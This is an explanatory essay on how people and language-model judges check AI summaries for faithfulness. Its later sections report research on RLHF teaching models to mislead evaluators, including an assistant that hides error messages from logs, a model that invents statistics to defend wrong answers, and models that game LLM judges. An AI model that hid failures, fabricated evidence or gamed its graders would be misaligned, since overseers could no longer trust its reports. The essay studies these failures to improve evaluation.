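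Imperfect model judges can still be useful, since people disagree about summaries too. A model that agrees with people as much as they agree with each other might be a reasonable substitute for a human judge.

### How a model checks a summary

The simplest method is to give a model the source and the summary and ask whether the summary is faithful. Many checkers instead split the summary into short claims, find the relevant source passages for each claim, label it as supported or unsupported, and combine the labels into a score.

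Take the story about August, who keeps glimpsing a frightening creature and whose elderly neighbor asks about "that dog of yours". Suppose that a summary says, "A neighbor with a failing mind asks August about her large dog, but August has no dog." A checker might produce this:

| Claim | Evidence in the story | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| A neighbor asks August about her large dog | The neighbor's question | Supported |
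| August has no dog | August's reply | Supported |
| The neighbor's mind is failing | August's conclusion about her | Supported |

The summary scores three out of three, but the story implies that the neighbor has seen the creature and that her mind may be fine. The evidence is in earlier scenes that don't mention the neighbor, so a search for passages about her would probably miss it. The third claim also rests only on August's opinion. *GSAR* (2026), which proposes a different scoring method, criticizes earlier checkers for giving equal weight to claims with strong and weak evidence. A model that processes the whole story at once is more likely to make the connection, but it could still miss it.

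Some checkers use a small model trained to estimate whether one text follows from another, a relation called entailment. *Faithful by Design* (2026) used such a model to check 1,800 AI-written summaries of clinical trials. It compared each sentence with the trial record, counted the sentence as supported if the estimated probability of entailment was above 0.5, and scored the summary by its share of supported sentences. A summary with one false sentence in twenty scores 95% by this method, although it is unfaithful under the strict rule.

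The choice of entailment model matters a great deal. When Schmidtová and colleagues tried one from the same family on hotel highlights, its scores correlated with people's judgments at only 0.08, while a newer model's scores reached 0.67.

Splitting a summary into claims doesn't always help. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested evaluation with and without splitting on four collections of labeled summaries. GPT-4o averaged 73% balanced accuracy when it checked separate claims and about 77% when it judged whole summaries, though the prompts also differed. In STORYSUMM, by contrast, the best automatic method checked claims one by one.

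### Five models and a group of cancer experts

The best recent evidence for model judges comes from oncology. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues (2026) had ten models summarize research on prostate cancer and collected lay summaries that people had written of other cancer papers. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, extracted almost 20,000 claims from the summaries and voted on whether each paper's title and abstract supported them. Clinical experts also reviewed 631 claims.

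The model panel and the expert panel agreed at a kappa of 0.67, while individual experts agreed with each other at only 0.43. The first figure compares panels and the second compares individuals, so the gap doesn't show that the models were more reliable than the experts. If judges make occasional random mistakes, a vote cancels many of them, so two panels will agree more often than two individuals. Individual models agreed with each other at 0.40, no better than the experts did.

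The 0.67 is also the highest result from the several voting rules the researchers tried, and it came from requiring four of the five models to accept a claim. Most of the claims compared had only two expert reviewers, and the analysis excluded claims that experts felt unable to judge. Even so, the study supports replacing a small group of outside experts with a vote of several models, at least for checking claims against an abstract.

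Stenzl and colleagues also planted errors by having GPT-4o alter 1,076 claims in three ways: subtly, moderately, and so that they contradicted the original. The models accepted fewer claims as the changes became more severe, and they rejected most of the contradictory ones. But the models compared the altered claims with the summaries they came from, which is easier than checking them against a long paper.

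The panel marked 40.6% of the claims in the human-written lay summaries as unfaithful, compared with 9.6% of those in the models' scientific summaries. The researchers suspect that the writers added context to help lay readers. Some of the writers were probably the papers' authors, since PLOS, one of the two publishers involved, asks authors for lay summaries. The panel saw only the title and abstract, so it couldn't distinguish an invented detail from one that appeared later in the paper or that the author knew.

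### What agreement with people can show

Sometimes a model disagrees with people because the people are wrong. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check two older collections of news summaries that experts had labeled. Two of the researchers then reread 141 summaries on which the models and the original label did not all agree.

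In 84 of these cases, the two models agreed with each other but not with the label, and the researchers sided with the models in 70 of them. When both models reported an error that the original experts had missed, the researchers confirmed it in 43 of 44 cases.

The researchers saw the models' explanations before deciding, which may have swayed them. In STORYSUMM, GPT-4's suggestions had persuaded workers to accept errors that weren't there. The researchers also tended to side with claims that there was an error. They accepted most of Gemini's lone dissents, which usually reported an error, and rejected most of GPT-5 Mini's, which usually reported none. Still, the result makes it hard to treat the original labels as the truth.

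Faulty labels can make a good judge look worse than a bad one. Suppose 40 of 100 summaries are unfaithful, but the labelers caught only 30. A judge that misses the same ten gets a perfect score, while one that catches all 40 gets a balanced accuracy of 93%, because its ten extra catches count as false alarms. Zhang and colleagues warn of a similar problem: if people pass summaries that are mostly right, a checker that does the same will rank above a stricter one.

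The scores don't show whether those ten errors were ones that only an author would notice. Agreement with outside readers shows that a model can replace them, but the model would also miss the errors they miss.

Even a crude method can agree fairly well with people. Schmidtová and colleagues found that the number of words a hotel highlight shared with its description had a correlation of 0.63 with people's judgments, although a word count can easily miss the difference between "has a pool" and "has no pool".

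The language models in their study varied widely in strictness. GPT-4o marked 556 errors, while two groups of crowdworkers marked 320 and 315 in the same highlights. The crowdworkers' marks were unreliable, but GPT-4o often gave nonsensical reasons for its marks. The model o3-mini marked very few errors, but its marks were accurate. Asking the models to be more lenient led them to mark more errors, so adjusting the prompt may not fix a judge that is too strict.

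### Models that prefer their own summaries

A model judge can also favor its own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare news summaries written by the models and by people, and the models tended to prefer their own. The researchers could detect this bias without human ratings, because if two models each prefer their own summary of the same article, they can't both be right.

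GPT-4 also recognized its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries better increased their preference for those summaries. This suggests that recognition causes some of the bias, though the researchers acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove it. However, *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found no such bias when GPT-4 rated summaries of computer code.

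Newer models still show it. Liu and colleagues had five models from 2026 use a five-point scale to rate summaries written by people and by all five models. The table shows how much higher the human-written summaries scored on faithfulness than each model's summaries, with and without that model's ratings of its own work.

| Model | Human lead without self-ratings | Human lead with self-ratings |
|---|---|---|
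| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.38 | 0.32 |

The differences look small because each self-rating is only one of five ratings. To move the average that far, Claude must have rated its own summaries more than a point higher than the other judges did. For Kimi the gap was about 0.3 points. Some of this could be general leniency, but it is a good reason not to let a model grade itself. Liu and colleagues left self-ratings out of their main results. Google DeepMind (2024) tried to reduce the same bias in its own test by using judges from three companies.

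The AI judges agreed with the crowdworkers on which of two summaries was more faithful in 73% to 83% of comparisons, including those that involved a judge's own summary. Liu and colleagues had admitted only the 167 of 787 crowdworker applicants whose ratings resembled those of experts with doctorates.

### Models that prefer machine-written text

Using another company's model as the judge doesn't help if models generally prefer machine-written text. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had nine small models choose between a human-written summary and a model's summary of the same article. The models rarely chose the human one. Nearly all of them preferred the machine-written summary most strongly when the two differed most in wording.

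Choosing the machine-written summary may sometimes have been correct. The researchers asked for the "best" summary, not the most faithful, and used only one human summary per article. Zhang and colleagues point out that some came from a news collection whose human summaries can include stray text from web pages. A bias toward machine-written text is also not inevitable, since the larger judges in Liu and colleagues' study preferred human summaries in 70% to 95% of comparisons.

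But a large model can have it too. In *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 105 people who had written AI papers compared anonymous literature reviews on topics they knew. They ranked human drafts first among ten sources on every criterion. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, judged 500 of the same comparisons and ranked the human drafts eighth.

The model's ranking had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' on coverage and 0.44 on claim support (whether a review backed its claims with relevant citations). Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model agreed with experts moderately well on coverage but not on claim support. With only ten sources, that difference is too small to mean much. Much of the disagreement also comes from the human drafts. Among the nine AI systems, the model and the experts chose the same top two and bottom two for claim support.

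The results of individual comparisons are more worrying, because on claim support the model matched the experts' choices only 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. But by a slightly different measure, the experts agreed with each other only 56% of the time on claim support, compared with 83% on coverage. If experts disagree this often about which review supports its claims better, their verdicts are a poor test of a model. Two model judges agreed with each other about 75% of the time on the same question, probably because they shared a standard that the experts didn't.

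Examples of human judgments can improve a model judge. When Zhao and colleagues showed the model experts' decisions on similar reviews, its correlation with the experts on claim support rose from 0.44 to 0.67. Tamber and colleagues did the same for news summaries, giving the judge nine other summaries of the same article in which people had marked the errors. The best judge's balanced accuracy rose from 69% to 84% on Bao and colleagues' difficult collection, though it still missed 74 of 396 unfaithful summaries. Their method works only if people have already marked errors in other summaries of the same article.

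### Leaderboards and tests in 2026

Public leaderboards rank models by how often their summaries contain errors, but another model usually checks the summaries. The AI company Vectara has models summarize a private set of articles, then uses its own checker to score each summary from 0 to 1. Anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Tamber and colleagues, nearly all of whom worked at Vectara, tested an open version of the checker on Bao and colleagues' collection. It scored between 53% and 67%, depending on whether it checked whole summaries or separate claims. The test was hard because Bao and colleagues had chosen articles on which this checker and others disagreed.

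Researchers can avoid relying on human labels by planting errors themselves. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes HaluCheck, a November 2026 test for which models altered accurate texts in obvious, moderate and subtle ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected errors in real-world facts with about 84% accuracy, while most of the other 13 models scored between 50% and 70%. The models did worse at locating and correcting the errors.

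This part of the test measured knowledge of the world, because the models had no source to compare the text with. Another part was closer to checking faithfulness, in which the models had to judge whether an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) had misreported its instructions or results. The best score on this part was 72% in English and 65% in Chinese.

Because the researchers planted the errors themselves, they know exactly what they changed. But they planted wrong names, altered numbers and invented details, which are easier to create on demand than a missed implication in a story. A model could do well on such a test and still miss what the neighbor's question implies about August's creature.

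Researchers also test many new checkers on old collections. *Just Ask Jev* (September 2026) used collections from 2023 and 2024 to test how well its checker detects hallucinations.

### No recent test against authors

No study appears to have compared an AI judge from 2025 or 2026 with source authors. The only direct comparison used fiction writers, and its weak results for GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 are not a reliable guide to current models. Newer models can find errors that experts miss in news summaries, so they might also find more of the errors that fiction writers noticed, since most of those were visible in the stories.

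A better model would still lack information the author left out, such as the pause in the physician's trial. At best, it could flag "stopped" as ambiguous, and someone would then have to ask the physician.

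## How often only the author notices an error

Nobody knows how often errors like the one about the physician's trial occur. To find out, researchers would have to give the same summaries to source authors and to other readers, then work out why the authors objected when the others did not. No published study appears to have done this. *Reading Subtext* compared writers with language models but not with other people, and the *FABLES* readers had not written the books. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a related survey, in which the organizers of the AI conference AAAI-26 collected 5,834 responses from authors, reviewers and chairs about AI-written reviews of papers. But the survey asked for opinions of whole reviews, on criteria such as technical accuracy, and the reviews were critiques rather than summaries.

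The closest estimate comes from graduate students who checked 60 of the fiction writers' complaints and failed to confirm at most seven, or 12%. With a sample that small, the true share could be from about 6% to 22%. For some of the seven, the students may have disputed only the type of error, not whether there was one. The list they checked also left out most complaints that no passage in the story supported, which are the ones that matter here.

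### Estimating what nobody found

Ecologists use a method called capture–recapture to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and fish again. If half of the second catch carries a mark, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, trace the method's use in software inspection to 1992, when researchers began treating the defects each inspector found as one catch.

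In STORYSUMM, the sentence-by-sentence workers found 35 unfaithful summaries and the experts found 43, with 24 in common. The workers therefore caught 56% of those the experts found. If they also caught 56% of all the unfaithful summaries, the total is 35 × 43 / 24, or about 63. The two groups together found 54, so they would have missed about nine. The third protocol, which used GPT-4's suggestions, raised the count to 60.

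The other two pairs of protocols give similar answers. The table counts only the suggested errors that Subbiah and colleagues accepted as real.

| Protocols compared | Found by the first | Found by the second | Found by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence by sentence; discussing experts | 35 | 43 | 24 | 63 |
| Sentence by sentence; suggested errors | 35 | 50 | 29 | 60 |
| Discussing experts; suggested errors | 43 | 50 | 35 | 61 |

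These estimates count summaries rather than errors, so the three protocols could have missed errors even though the estimates suggest they left almost nothing to find. If the workers objected to a wrong name and the experts to a wrong motive in the same summary, that summary counts as overlap, although neither group noticed the error the other found.

False alarms push the estimate up. Before the researchers removed these, the protocol with suggested errors had marked 65 summaries, but the sentence-by-sentence workers had still marked only 29 of them. The estimate would have been 35 × 65 / 29, or 78 instead of 60. Takamatsu and colleagues describe the same problem in wildlife research, where a mistake in reading an animal's DNA creates a "ghost" that nobody catches again. A source author's unfounded complaints would also raise the estimate, because other judges would rarely repeat them.

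### Judges with similar habits

The formula assumes that the judges search independently, so that one judge finding an error doesn't change the chance that the other will find it. This is rarely true of readers, because some errors, such as a wrong name in the first sentence, are easy for everyone to find, while others, such as a misread hint, are hard for everyone.

Suppose a set of summaries contains 100 errors, 60 obvious and 40 subtle. Two judges work separately, and each catches 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. Each finds 58 errors, and both find about 49 of the same ones. The formula gives an estimated total of 58 × 58 / 49, or about 69, instead of 100. Together the judges have found 67, so they would conclude that they had found nearly all of the errors.

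Dependence can also reduce the overlap between two searches. In an earlier study of mathematics textbooks, some of the Lean paper's researchers searched for citations by label and then by name. Only 21% of the citations by label also turned up by name, because an author who uses a label doesn't need to give the name too. The small overlap made the estimated total too high. Something similar could happen with summaries if one judge looked only for wrong numbers and another only for wrong motives.

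With three searches, a standard refinement allows each pair to overlap more or less than chance would produce. All three STORYSUMM protocols caught 20 of the summaries. Exactly two protocols caught another 4, 9 and 15, depending on the pair, and only one protocol caught another 2, 4 and 6. The refined estimate of how many all three missed is (20 × 2 × 4 × 6) / (4 × 9 × 15), or about two summaries. These counts are so small that the real figure could easily be zero or more than ten.

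Language models are likely to violate the assumption more than people do. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared AI-written and human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of the pairs compared, and the human reviewers in 3%. Part of the difference may come from journal editors, who often pick reviewers with different specialties, and from a limit of five criticisms per AI review, which favors the obvious ones. But *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found the same pattern when models and experts listed the limitations of cancer research papers. The models tended to pick similar limitations, while the experts picked different, complementary ones. If two LLM judges agree on nearly everything, the estimate of what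 they both missed would be low even if they had missed many errors.

### Errors that no outsider can catch

A worse problem, even with independent judges, is that some errors may be undetectable to both. These errors appear on neither judge's list, so they don't affect the overlap between the lists, and the formula estimates only the number of errors that the judges could have found.

Outside judges cannot show how often only the author would notice an error. Of the 96 STORYSUMM summaries, 36 passed all three protocols. The counts of 35, 43 and 24 would be the same whether the Reddit writers would have objected to none of those 36 or to all of them. Adding more outside readers, however careful, would not help.

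Using the author as one of the two searchers doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose an author marks 20 real errors and a careful outsider catches 15 of them. The formula puts the outsider's detection rate at 75% and counts the other five as bad luck or inattention. The result is the same whether the outsider skipped those lines or the source lacked the information needed to spot the errors. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing the reasons behind the marks.

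### Writers labeling their own feelings

*Authors Should Label Their Own Documents* (Ma, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) makes the missing comparison, but for judgments of what a writer was feeling. Users of a commercial chatbot answered multiple-choice questions about their mood during a conversation, choosing from four plausible answers written by a language model. Outsiders then read the conversation and tried to pick the answer the user had chosen. The comparison covered 1,962 questions and 327 users, and random guessing would have matched 25% of the answers.

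| Outside judges, three per question | Matched the writer | Matched when all three agreed | Agreement with each other (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 43% | 51% | 0.36 |
| Volunteers the researchers picked and briefed | 42% | 63% | 0.12 |
| Mechanical Turk workers | 33% | 37% | 0.07 |

The models agreed with each other far more than the volunteers did, but were no better at matching the writer. All three models chose the same answer to 746 questions, and on about half of them the writer chose a different one. The volunteers did better when they were unanimous, but they answered only 300 of the questions and were unanimous on 46.

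Some of these mismatches are probably the users' fault. They earned eight cents an answer and could finish in about ten seconds, and several options might have fit. Ma and colleagues tested whether the users' answers were informative by having models predict a user's next answer from five earlier ones. The best model was right 47% of the time with the user's own labels and 44% with the volunteers' labels, so the users' labels were only slightly more informative. Some of the researchers work for the company behind the chatbot, and they offer author labeling as a service.

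For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who selected the emotions they had expressed from a list of 28 options. Six outsiders and five language models labeled each post. The researchers scored the majority labels with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a judge misses an emotion the writer chose or adds one the writer didn't. Outsiders who shared the writer's age group, gender and race scored 0.32, and those who differed on at least two of these scored 0.28. The models scored higher, at 0.40, mainly because they missed fewer emotions.

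Outsiders did well when a post contained a word like "happy" but badly when the emotion was less explicit. One writer introduced a pet ringneck dove named Toki and labeled the post with love, excitement and optimism, but its only hints of those feelings were an exclamation mark and a smiley. Many of the other difficult posts were replies in public Reddit discussions that the outsiders could not see. Some writers also chose "neutral" for posts that sounded emotional. Li and colleagues suspected that some of the writers' labels were careless but kept them because no one else can check what a writer felt.

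In Yeo and Jaidka's *Understanding Annotator Perception* (2025), buyers wrote 1,400 reviews of expensive purchases and rated their own reactions, and two Mechanical Turk workers rated each review. The workers' ratings of whether the buyer would purchase again or recommend the product correlated at 0.47 with the buyers' own. The workers agreed least with the buyers about how far circumstances were responsible for what happened, and they often left that question unanswered. This resembles the physician's trial, where the report gives the event but not its cause.

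The review *Empathy Detection from Text, Audiovisual, Audio or Physiological Signals* (2023) gives some support to outside evaluators. It covers 13 datasets that participants labeled themselves and 30 that outsiders labeled. Models did better on a set of conversations labeled by outsiders than on essays that the same participants had labeled themselves, which may mean that outsiders are more consistent. But the texts also differed, and a consistent label can still be wrong about what the writer felt. The review recommends collecting both kinds of label for the same material.

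None of these percentages can be used as the rate of author-only errors in summaries. Moods are among the most private kinds of information, whereas most sentences in a summary concern things the source states. The studies are most relevant to summaries of fiction, which often describe what characters feel, and least relevant to summaries of papers with a methods section. The researchers also didn't show outsiders the writer's answer and ask whether they could see it when they reread the text.

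### An experiment that could measure the rate

A better experiment would test that question on summaries. Before seeing any summary, source authors would write down what they had meant by the more ambiguous passages in their texts, which would make it harder to invent an intention later to defend a complaint. The authors, outside experts, crowdworkers and LLM judges would then mark the same summaries separately, highlighting the wrong words and giving a reason.

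Then the judges would see each other's marks, without names. The outsiders would first see each objection an author made, with any passage she cited, and accept or reject the objection. If they rejected it, they would read the rest of her explanation, including anything the source leaves out, and decide again.

| Outsiders' response to the author's mark | Likely explanation | Example from the invented drug trial |
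|---|---|---|
| Accept it once they see the passage | They overlooked the error or lacked the skill to recognize it | "Eighty patients took the drug" |
| Accept it only after learning something unstated | Author-only error | "The trial ended in March" |
| Reject it both times | Difference of opinion, or the author is wrong | The physician wants the summary to call the drug promising |

Differences between the outsiders would also be informative. If the outside experts accepted the objection to "The drug has no effect on pain" and the crowdworkers did not, the crowdworkers would be lacking knowledge of statistics, which people other than the author can supply. The authors would also respond to the outsiders' marks, which would show how many errors the authors had missed in summaries of their own work.

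People may accept a complaint just because someone has made it, as the STORYSUMM workers did with some of GPT-4's suggestions. To check for this, the researchers could mix in false complaints of their own and count how many the outsiders accept. They would also need to let outsiders reject complaints, since reporters rejected most of the complaints that news sources made about their stories and were sometimes right to do so.

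In the study of AI reviewers, 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms for correctness, importance and evidence, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism. To estimate a proportion p to within a margin d with 95% confidence, researchers need about 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d² independent marks. If 10% of authors' marks are author-only errors, estimating that share to within three percentage points takes about 385 marks. At nine and a half minutes per mark, one reader would need about 61 hours to judge them.

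Finding enough errors would be harder. The fiction writers marked only 16 faithfulness errors in GPT-4's summaries, which numbered at most 25. At that rate, finding 385 errors would take about 600 summaries, or more if newer models make fewer mistakes.

The marks also have to be independent, but marks by the same writer are not, because a writer who leaves a lot unstated will probably do so throughout a story. If marks by the same writer had even a modest correlation of 0.2, the 104 errors that seven writers marked in *Reading Subtext* would be worth about 28 independent ones, and the margin of error around a 10% estimate would be 11 percentage points. A few marks from each of several hundred writers would be much more useful than many marks from a few writers.

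Researchers could find those authors through a large conference, which already has their contact details and reviewers who have read the papers. In medicine, they could also use recordings of appointments. In the pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used software that listens to appointments and drafts the notes, and physicians checked 356 of the drafts for omissions, inventions and other errors. If patients agreed to let researchers keep the recordings, an outsider could check a draft against everything said in the room. The recordings would not capture what the physician noticed or intended but never said aloud, though a test result or a later prescription might confirm some of her account.

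## What training does when the judge misses some errors

If a developer uses a judge only to measure a model's errors and the judge misses some, the count will be too low, but a developer who knows roughly how many it misses can correct for that. Missed errors do more harm in training, because the model is rewarded only for removing the errors the judge notices.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's outputs, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which output people will prefer. They then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores higher. Some developers now use an LLM judge's verdict as the reward instead of collecting human comparisons.

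In a hypothetical example, each summary has two errors before training: a plain one, such as a wrong name, and a subtle one, such as a misread motive. The judge catches 90% of the plain errors and 20% of the subtle ones, and training removes the same share of each.

| Errors per summary | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 0.1 |
| Subtle | 1 | 0.8 |
| Total | 2 | 0.9 |
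| Caught by the judge | 1.1 | 0.25 |

The true number of errors falls by 55%, but the number the judge catches falls by 77%. The share of errors that are subtle rises from half to 89%. Training improves the summaries, but it also reduces the share of errors the judge catches from 55% to 28%. A developer who corrected the later count using the 55% catch rate measured before training would estimate 0.45 errors per summary, half the real number. A second round of training with the same judge would leave 0.65 errors per summary, nearly all of them subtle.

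An author-only error has a catch rate of zero with any outside judge, so this kind of training would never remove it.

Judges catch some kinds of error more often than others, as the easy and hard errors in STORYSUMM showed. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes an attempt to improve an LLM judge of AI-written clinical notes by rewriting its instructions. All 21 versions were better at detecting additions and alterations than omissions, by 15 to 49 percentage points. Training a model with any of them would discourage inventing symptoms more than omitting them.

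The example assumes that training removes errors only to the extent that the judge catches them. The real effect could be milder if a model that learns to avoid wrong names also makes fewer errors about motives. It could be worse if the model learns to replace obvious errors with subtle ones.

### When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyze this problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In one example, an AI assistant installs software and a person judges its work from a log. The assistant can hide error messages. If the person tends to assume that a log without errors means nothing went wrong, RLHF teaches the assistant to hide failures.

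Let G be the true value of what the assistant did, and G_obs the value the evaluator expects after seeing only part of it. The evaluator overestimates G by E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G) or underestimates it by E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs). Let J and J_obs be the averages of G and G_obs over everything a model does. Training should raise J, but ordinary RLHF raises J_obs.

Lang and colleagues define two ways in which a model can fail compared with a reference model:

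- Deceptive inflation: the average overestimate is larger, and J_obs is higher. The model looks better partly because the evaluator is more mistaken about it.
- Overjustification: the average underestimate is smaller, but J is lower. The model gives the evaluator a more accurate impression of its work, at too high a cost to the work itself.

They prove that a model with the highest J_obs, but not the highest J, must show at least one of these failures compared with a model that has the highest J but not the highest J_obs. By definition, J_obs − J equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The first model has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the second, so this difference is larger for the first model. Its average overestimate must therefore be larger, its average underestimate smaller, or both.

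The result depends on several conditions. What happened must fully determine what the evaluator sees. The evaluator must choose between outcomes by their expected value, with some random noise, an assumption Lang and colleagues admit is unrealistic. The training method must treat the evaluator as having seen everything, and it must have unlimited comparisons to learn from.

For summaries, the evaluator might be a judge who has only skimmed the source. Deceptive inflation could be a confident explanation of a character's motives that the judge never checks. Overjustification could be a summary that includes so many quotations to prove its accuracy that it leaves out the ending.

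The theorem compares the trained model with an ideal one, not with the same model before training, so it is consistent with the invented example, where training helped. "Deceptive" doesn't imply that the model intends to deceive anyone.

Knowing exactly what the evaluator can't see doesn't always solve the problem. In one version of the software example, two outcomes look identical in the log, so the person's choices reveal only their average value. Similarly, no amount of feedback from a judge who has only the physician's report could teach a model whether the trial ended or paused.

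### Readers with three minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this question. The researchers trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, to answer questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. For each question, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five readers hired through Upwork, who had access to the passage, then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In a second task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a model's computer program worked.

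The researchers trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models, one based on general preferences between chatbot answers and one built for this task. The table shows how the judges did before and after RLHF.

| Task | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
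| Programming | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

Training raised the judges' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved the models' accuracy. Less effort by the judges doesn't explain this, since the readers used their full three minutes before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

The trained model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and supported them with invented or selectively chosen evidence. One reader accepted a wrong answer about open-access publishing because the model had made up statistics. The model's programs became harder to read, so the students relied on a few tests of their own, which the faulty programs often passed. They probably passed because training had rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, to imitate how people check code.

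Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later argued, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that bugs may explain much of the result of the question-answering experiment. Their longer account, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, explains that the training code cut each passage to 482 tokens, which usually left too little to answer the question. The reward model didn't receive the passage. When they repeated the training with the general reward, the trained model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

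They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. The newer model's accuracy rose along with its reward. They did this for only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the test with human judges. Wen and some of his coauthors replied that cutting long texts is common in training, and that withholding the passage imitated people who have no time to check it.

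The criticism makes the question-answering results weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. They are still relevant to errors that only the original author can catch, because neither the model nor its reward model had the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones, so the model could earn more reward only by sounding right. The programming result is less affected, although the experiment's code also cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions.

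### Rewarding what outsiders prefer

RLHF became well known partly through summarization. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used Reddit posts whose writers had added their own short summary, or "TL;DR". Paid labelers compared summaries of the same post, and OpenAI researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model and then summarizers. The labelers preferred the larger summarizer's output to the posters' own summaries about 65% of the time, after an adjustment for length.

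The posters were summarizing their own texts, but they wrote for other Reddit users and without the labelers' instructions, so this may not show that a model can summarize a text better than its author. Those instructions also capped a summary's accuracy score at 5 out of 7 if it included anything not in the post, however small, even if the poster knew it was true.

In one example, a young man asks for advice about a date at the beach. He describes himself in the post as "really nervous and excited" and a bit scared. His own summary uses the word "terrified", while the model's uses "a bit nervous and excited". A labeler could reasonably object that "terrified" is stronger than the post. Only the young man knows whether it was accurate, and nobody asked him about either summary.

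When judging news summaries, the labelers often preferred an article's first three sentences to the highlights from the news site. The researchers looked at 20 cases where this preference was strong, and in ten of them the highlights contained information missing from the article. Like the extra details in the BBC journalists' opening sentences, this information was probably true but looked invented to the labelers.

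Training of this kind discourages guessing, but it also teaches the model to satisfy a reader who knows only the text. If an author and an outsider read a sentence differently, the training rewards the outsider's reading.

Stiennon and colleagues also tested what happens when training optimizes too strongly for a high reward. The labelers liked the summaries more at first but less with further training, even though the reward model predicted that they would like them more. The researchers could detect this because the labelers still noticed flaws that the reward model missed. If the labelers had missed the same flaws, their ratings would have kept rising too.

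### Which of a judge's mistakes spread

A judge's occasional errors may do little damage. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two small models in 814 runs to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". In one test, they made the grader accept an arbitrary 35% of possible wrong answers. After training, the grader accepted more than 80% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, because the model had memorized which ones the grader would accept. On new questions, the grader accepted 35% or 36% of wrong answers, no more than expected by chance.

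Consistent mistakes had a different effect. One strict judge rejected 11 of the model's 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The model then refused to answer 98% of the new questions of this kind that it had previously answered correctly, including one about the capital of the Roman Empire. The problem did not show up in its overall accuracy or its rate of saying "I don't know". A vote of five judges caused much the same loss because the judges shared the doubt. A much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did not cause this loss.

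Yue and Vance studied correct answers that a judge wrongly rejected, not errors it missed, and they did not test longer writing. But their results suggest that a crowdworker who sometimes skips a line is a safer source of training data than one who never questions a narrator's account of himself.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) studied missed errors directly by training small models on school math problems, with rewards from an LLM judge that did not have the correct answers. The table shows the smallest model's results on new problems.

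| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The larger judges were harder to fool, but even the largest accepted more answers while the model got no better. One solution it accepted, from a slightly larger model, was correct until the last line, where the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. When Wang rewarded that larger model for correct answers rather than for the judge's approval, its accuracy rose by about five percentage points. The smallest model did not clearly improve even then, but its accuracy didn't collapse.

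Checking the trained model with a different judge may not reveal the problem. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a model learned to satisfy three judges at once, and the share of its wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a fourth judge, not used in training, rose from 56% to 85%. The model's true accuracy did not change. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that training with judges that reason before answering gave better results than training with judges that don't, but that the trained models succeeded partly by producing outputs that also deceived other LLM judges.

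### Whether better models solve the problem

A better model might make fewer errors of every kind, including those that no judge penalized. If the model in the invented example had started with half as many errors of each kind, its summaries would contain 0.45 errors on average after the same training, instead of 0.9. People who only read the summaries would be much better off, even though 89% of the remaining errors would still be subtle.

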